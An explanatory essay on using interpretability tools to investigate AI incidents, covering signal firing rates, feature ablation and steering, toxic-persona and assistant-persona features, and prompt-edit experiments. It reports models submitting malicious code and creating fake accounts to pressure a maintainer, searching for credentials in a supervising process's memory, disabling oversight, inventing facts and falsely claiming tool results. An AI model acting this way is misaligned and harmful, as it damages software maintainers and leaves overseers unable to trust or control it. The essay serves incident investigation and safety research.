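The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs were affected. The tests deliberately allowed internet access.

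Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. The study supports the conclusion that the justifications were unreliable, but it examined what the models wrote and did and did not test Anthropic's internal signals.

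The results of the two investigations seem to conflict on one point. AISI's researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the model's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In Anthropic's experiment, an unambiguous statement stopped the upload completely. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic's came immediately before the next action, and its reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. The tasks and the wording also differed.

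Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can reanalyse the model's reasoning, but they would need access to its activations to repeat the T-lens and NLA measurements. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, to investigate all four incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation by 5 November, when it released a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

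### The T-lens result as a complete statement

The T-lens result can be stated most fully because Anthropic reports a rate for both groups. The table lists the details given in the assessment's main text and those a reader would still need.

| Part of the statement | Given | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations compared | Unspoken doubt about the simulation | A specific rival explanation |
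| Event | Elevated scores for words such as "probably" | The full list of words and the threshold |
| Unit | Token positions | The number of sentences and actions they come from |
| Counts | 11.6% | The number of positions, and how many had elevated scores |
| Control | 8.2% in a matched control | What it was matched on, and its counts |
| Interval | None | An interval that allows for related tokens |
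| Choice of signal | Two example words | When Anthropic chose the words, and what else it tried |

With invented details in place of the missing ones, a complete version might read:

The investigators compared two explanations for Mythos 5's statements that its environment was simulated. The first is that the model had doubts it did not write down, and the second is that it had no doubts and the T-lens responded to the way it phrases conclusions. They counted the token positions at which any of eight uncertainty words scored above a fixed threshold. There were 580 among 5,000 positions (11.6%) in 200 sentences that called the environment simulated, and 410 among 5,000 (8.2%) in 200 control sentences from the same transcript, in which the model drew other conclusions without hedging. The ratio of the two rates is 1.4, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 2.0 after allowing for correlation within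 sentences. The investigators chose the words and the threshold before they examined the transcript, and they tested no other groups of words. They have not measured how often sentences about a simulation produce scores above the threshold when the model has no doubts, so they cannot give a likelihood ratio for the two explanations. The result comes from a single transcript and does not give the probability that the model doubted what it wrote.

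## Whether a signal common in harmless use can still be a cause

A feature may fire constantly in harmless work and still have been necessary for a harmful output. Firing rates measure how well a signal separates harmful cases from harmless ones, so they can't rule this out. The credentials episode contains a plausible example. As the model looked for a way to sign its commit, a feature for persisting after failure fired after each error, along with features for fallback methods and for changing approach. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

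A persistence feature probably fires in most difficult debugging sessions. Suppose it fires in 95% of the harmless ones and in every session where the model searches for credentials. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so its firing is almost no evidence that something went wrong. Suppose also that the model searches for credentials in 80% of reruns, but in only 10% when an investigator removes the feature. Most of the searches would then depend on the feature. A high firing rate in harmless use therefore makes a signal less useful for diagnosis, but does not rule it out as a cause.

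Conversely, a signal that is rare in harmless use may not be a cause. A feature that fires in one harmless session in 10,000 and in every credential search has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, yet it may only indicate that the model is reading another program's memory, without causing the search. If the model still searches for credentials in 80% of reruns after the investigator removes this feature, she has no evidence that it contributed. To tell these cases apart, she has to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

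### Removing and adding a feature

Researchers mostly use two interventions. Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activation, and steering adds or subtracts a fixed amount of its direction:

ablation: x′ = x − f(x)·d

steering: x′ = x + s·d

Here x is the activation, d is the feature's direction, f(x) is how strongly the feature is active, and s is the steering strength chosen by the researcher. Ablation does nothing where the feature is inactive, but steering changes the activation at every token, so a negative s can push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use.

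Removing a feature tests whether the harm depended on it, while adding more of it tests whether the increase is enough to produce the harm. The two tests can give different results. An investigator explaining an incident usually needs the removal test, because the feature was already active.

### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic steered the model with the "unsafe and risky code" feature, one of those that had been active in the credentials episode. When Anthropic subtracted the feature, the model no longer considered reading the supervising process's memory and pursued the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic added it, the model also searched for credentials less often, but this was because it stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Both effects appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent.

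In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of such a feature made the misconduct more common, and refusals predominated only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both the forbidden action and something negative about it, so a small increase prompts the action while a large one triggers refusal. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all for negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity is low. Those three have a cosine of 0.13 with the feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

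The explanation fits the results, but the steering experiments matter more to an investigator. They suggest that an even stronger signal would have made the model stop. Without them, the feature could seem to have encouraged the misconduct, because it peaked when the model suggested tools for dumping the program's memory. An investigator would have concluded that the feature caused the misconduct after only subtracting it, but that it prevented misconduct after only adding it.

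A single summary number can hide the same pattern. For its experiments with emotion and persona vectors, Anthropic reports the rate of destructive actions after adding a vector minus the rate after subtracting it. If a model misbehaved in 60% of unsteered runs and in 20% of runs steered in either direction, that difference would be zero, even though both interventions had large effects. Readers also need the unsteered rate and the rates at several steering strengths in each direction.

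Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found another feature with a peak in the middle. The feature, from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The unsteered model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. The rate fell to 3% when they subtracted a large amount of the feature and to zero when they added the same amount. At a moderate positive strength, the model often replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition.

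A cleaner case came from Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting a disclaimer feature lowered the disclaimer rate from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as normal. Such cases may be uncommon, since a planned check of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent one. Still, they show that a label taken from a feature's strongest examples does not reliably predict the effect of changing that feature.

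### The toxic-persona feature

The best-known evidence that a feature can both distinguish bad behaviour and cause it comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data misbehaves in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o, each on thousands of wrong answers in a single field. One copy, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

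To find the features responsible, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and ranked the features by how much it rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strongest of these ranked tenth by increase in activity. It responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as villains in fiction, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

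Among the models the researchers examined, the change in this feature's average activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones. They had chosen the feature partly because its activity rose in nine of the misaligned models, so some separation was to be expected. The comparison was also between whole models, so it doesn't show how strongly the feature fires from one transcript to the next, which an investigator with one incident from one model would need to know.

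Wang and colleagues compared an unmodified GPT-4o's activity on 15,000 ordinary instructions with its activity on prompts that people had written to get round a model's rules. The feature was barely active on the ordinary instructions and most active on prompts that told the model to play a character without rules. Its peak strength separated these role-play prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other attempts to get round the rules with an AUC of 0.93. However, ordinary instructions are an easy control. The feature's strongest examples suggest that the work of novelists writing villains, or historians quoting war criminals, would be a much harder one.

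Adding the feature to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced them. Subtraction almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code but not after training on bad legal information, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Answers from the steered models were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly, and OpenAI compares the method to a "blunt instrument". The feature is therefore a cause of misalignment, but in some models other causes remained after its removal.

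The toxic-persona feature's causal role differed between kinds of misconduct. Wang and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. This copy scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, yet the feature was more active in it than in a copy that had not learned to cheat. The cheating model also more often disabled oversight, invented facts and claimed to have answers that required tools it did not have. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it disable oversight and invent facts more often, but did not increase the false claims about tools. The feature's extra activity seems to have accompanied those claims without being enough to produce them.

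Harmful outputs could also appear when the toxic-persona feature was not very active. This happened in some models that became incoherent and misaligned after training on answers written by people. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect, but a developer that monitored only this feature would still have missed the misalignment.

### A feature active at the start of every reply

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), a later paper from the same research group, examines the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. One of them, an "assistant persona" feature, is close to a real example of a common signal with a large effect. The paper reports that this feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the model's replies, and that no other feature in the SAE is more active there. It must therefore fire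 in nearly 100% of harmless replies, so its firing can't be evidence of harm.

Yet this feature's activity fell the most in the misaligned models, and restoring it was the most effective remedy. When the researchers added it back, the misalignment score fell below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of the answers were incoherent. An investigator who looked only for features that were active during an incident would have missed this one, because its activity had dropped. To notice the drop, she needs a record of the feature's normal activity.

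This does not prove that the loss caused the misalignment, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. Many of the features that worked best as remedies had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the toxic-persona feature and others like it as active drivers.

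### How well activity predicts effects

These results come from features that researchers selected for their effects. Most features that become more active during misconduct may have much weaker effects. In the ranking by Wang and colleagues, nine features increased in activity more than the toxic-persona feature did, but none of the nine was among the ten with the strongest steering effects.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why comparisons of activity cannot settle the matter. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two features always have the same strength, and the model's output depends only on the second:

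output = strength of feature 2

Across ordinary transcripts, the output rises by one whenever feature 1 rises by one. Removing feature 1 when its strength is 3 would not change the output, though an investigator relying on that pattern would expect it to fall by 3. More transcripts would not help her, because the two features always change together unless someone intervenes.

Guo and colleagues tested predictions on four open models, with tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and doing sums. One prediction came from a regression, which measures how a feature and the output vary together across prompts. The other came from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each number in the activation changed slightly:

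predicted effect = change to the activation · gradient of the output

When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression did worse than guessing partly because they counted predictions of no change as wrong. It used only the last token, so it often predicted no change for features active elsewhere. Regressions that used more tokens avoided most of these errors but still overestimated the effects.

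The researchers also tested which method could pick the most influential feature from a shortlist. Across 28 combinations of model and task, a statistical measure of importance based on activity ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in only three, while the gradient did so in 16. Gradients take little compute, but they describe the effects of small changes. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed strength, the gradient's prediction was badly wrong for most features.

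The evidence from Mythos Preview is mixed. Steering with emotion and rigour-related vectors changed destructive behaviour in the direction suggested by their activity before destructive actions. But when Anthropic compared the model before and after the later stages of training, it found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity had changed and how much it affected behaviour. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so an intervention on the released model may be a poor guide to what caused an incident involving an earlier version.

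Activity is still a sensible way to shortlist features, since nobody can test millions of them one at a time. The gradient can then help rank the shortlist, and an actual intervention has to confirm the result.

### When removing one feature changes nothing

A feature can also contribute to harm yet appear irrelevant when an investigator removes it, because another feature takes over. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed a similar effect with three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they subtracted any one of these at moderate strength, the model still wrote normal recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they subtracted all three together, some answers kept their layout but lost their content. One began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave the ingredients meaningless codes.

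Subtracting three features is a larger change than subtracting one, so the researchers also compared changes of roughly equal size. The meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers after subtracting all three together, and in 1 of 90 after a similarly large change to the philosophy feature alone. They appeared in none of the 360 answers from tests on five other sets of three features. It is therefore unlikely that just any three features would have the same effect, although the difference between 7 in 72 and 1 in 90 is less certain.

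In a cover-up, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion might replace one another in this way. If an investigator removed only the concealment feature and saw no change, concealment could still have played a role. To test this, she would have to remove the related features together, which is more likely to damage the model.

### Harmless controls for interventions

An intervention needs harmless controls just as a firing rate does. A model that can no longer write working commands will steal fewer credentials, but that tells the investigator nothing about why it stole them. She should therefore apply the same intervention to ordinary tasks, and compare it with an equally large change in a random direction. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

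| Change to the model | Reruns with a credential search | Ordinary debugging tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| Remove feature A | 20% | 88% |
| Remove feature B | 20% | 40% |
| Random change of the same size | 74% | 86% |

Removing feature A prevents most of the searches and hardly affects ordinary work. Removing feature B prevents just as many but also halves the model's success at debugging. The random change does little damage, so B has an effect of its own. B might be the persistence feature, without which the model gives up at the first error whether it is stealing credentials or fixing a bug. Removing B might instead make the model produce nonsense. The investigator has to read the failed tasks to find out which happened. Removing a cause that is common in harmless work should damage that work, so the damage alone does not invalidate the result.

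Automatic checks can miss nonsense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual checks, for very short answers and repeated words, reported no faulty text in conditions where the model's vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Changing the model's activity in a random direction, at the strength they used for comparison, also reduced the variety of the text by about a third. An investigator can therefore use a random direction to measure how much damage a change of that size does in general, and should look for an effect beyond it.

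The size of the change is easy to get wrong. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared removing SAE features with steering along a single direction that does not come from an SAE. Removing features seemed more efficient when steering was spread over all the model's layers. On one model, the result reversed once both methods acted on the same layer. No single feature turned the studied behaviour on or off by itself.

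Luo and colleagues also removed large sets of random features. In one model this severely damaged mathematical reasoning but barely changed scores on a test of general knowledge, so a single harmless benchmark is not enough to show that a removal spares other abilities. In another model, removing random features changed the activations far less than removing the same number of chosen features. A control that matches the number of features but not the strength of the intervention makes the chosen features look more special than they are.

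### Changing the prompt instead

An investigator can also test causes by editing the prompt instead of the activations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts and tries to explain it this way. For each behaviour, an investigating model runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it changes something in the prompt, has the target model answer again and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a model made a programming error, apparently because the names of two parameters misled it. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

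The researchers used these measured results to test interpretability tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' output, but the causal link between them almost never did.

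This result is important for incident reports, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Most of the behaviours were simpler than a cover-up, and system cards often use the tools to find out what a model believed, not what would have changed its answer. But many claims about belief imply causal ones. For example, saying that a model considered its workaround legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have gone ahead otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work was part of an Anthropic research programme, conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

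Prompt edits keep the model in states that it could reach in ordinary use, and outsiders can make these edits without access to the activations. Small samples limit how precisely the effect of an edit can be measured. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each version of a prompt, so a difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. An edit also changes many internal signals at once, so testing it can identify a cause in the prompt without showing which feature that cause acted through.

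Combining changes to the prompt with changes to the feature would help show whether the feature is a cause. Suppose an investigator replaces the user's remark "But you did it before!" with a neutral request. The model then searches for credentials in 30% of reruns instead of 80%, and the persistence feature becomes weaker. She could keep the neutral request but restore the feature to its original strength. If the searches returned to 80%, the remark probably worked through that feature or something closely tied to it. If they stayed at 30%, the feature probably responded to the remark without causing the searches. She would also need to set the feature to the same strength in harmless sessions, to check that it does not make the model reckless in general.

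### What an investigator may say

Firing rates and interventions together give four possible results. In the table, "common" and "rare" refer to harmless cases that match the incident.

| Firing in harmless cases | Effect of removing the signal | What an investigator may say |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Less harm | The harm depended partly on this signal, but its firing does not distinguish the incident from ordinary work. |
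| Common | No clear change | The signal's activity does not help to explain the incident. |
| Rare | Less harm | The signal distinguishes such incidents from ordinary work and contributed to the harm. |
| Rare | No clear change | The signal is useful for detecting such incidents, but there is no evidence that it contributed to them. |

A signal that is common in harmless use makes a poor alarm even if it helped cause the harmful output, and suppressing it would probably make the model worse at ordinary tasks. It is more useful to look for what normally keeps the same activity harmless but was missing in the incident. For the persistence feature, this might be a clear instruction to stop when credentials are unavailable.

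A signal that is both rare in ordinary use and causal gives the strongest explanation. The investigator should still name the behaviour and model version she tested, report the effect on ordinary tasks, and say whether she removed the signal or added more of it. If adding more also reduces the harm, as with the "unsafe and risky code" feature, she cannot describe the signal simply as a drive towards misconduct.

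A result of "no clear change" needs a margin of error. If 40 of 50 reruns are harmful without the intervention and 38 of 50 with it, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 12. The investigator could rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. She also could not rule out that another feature had compensated for the intervention. She could still use a rare signal of this kind to find similar incidents, even if it does not cause them.
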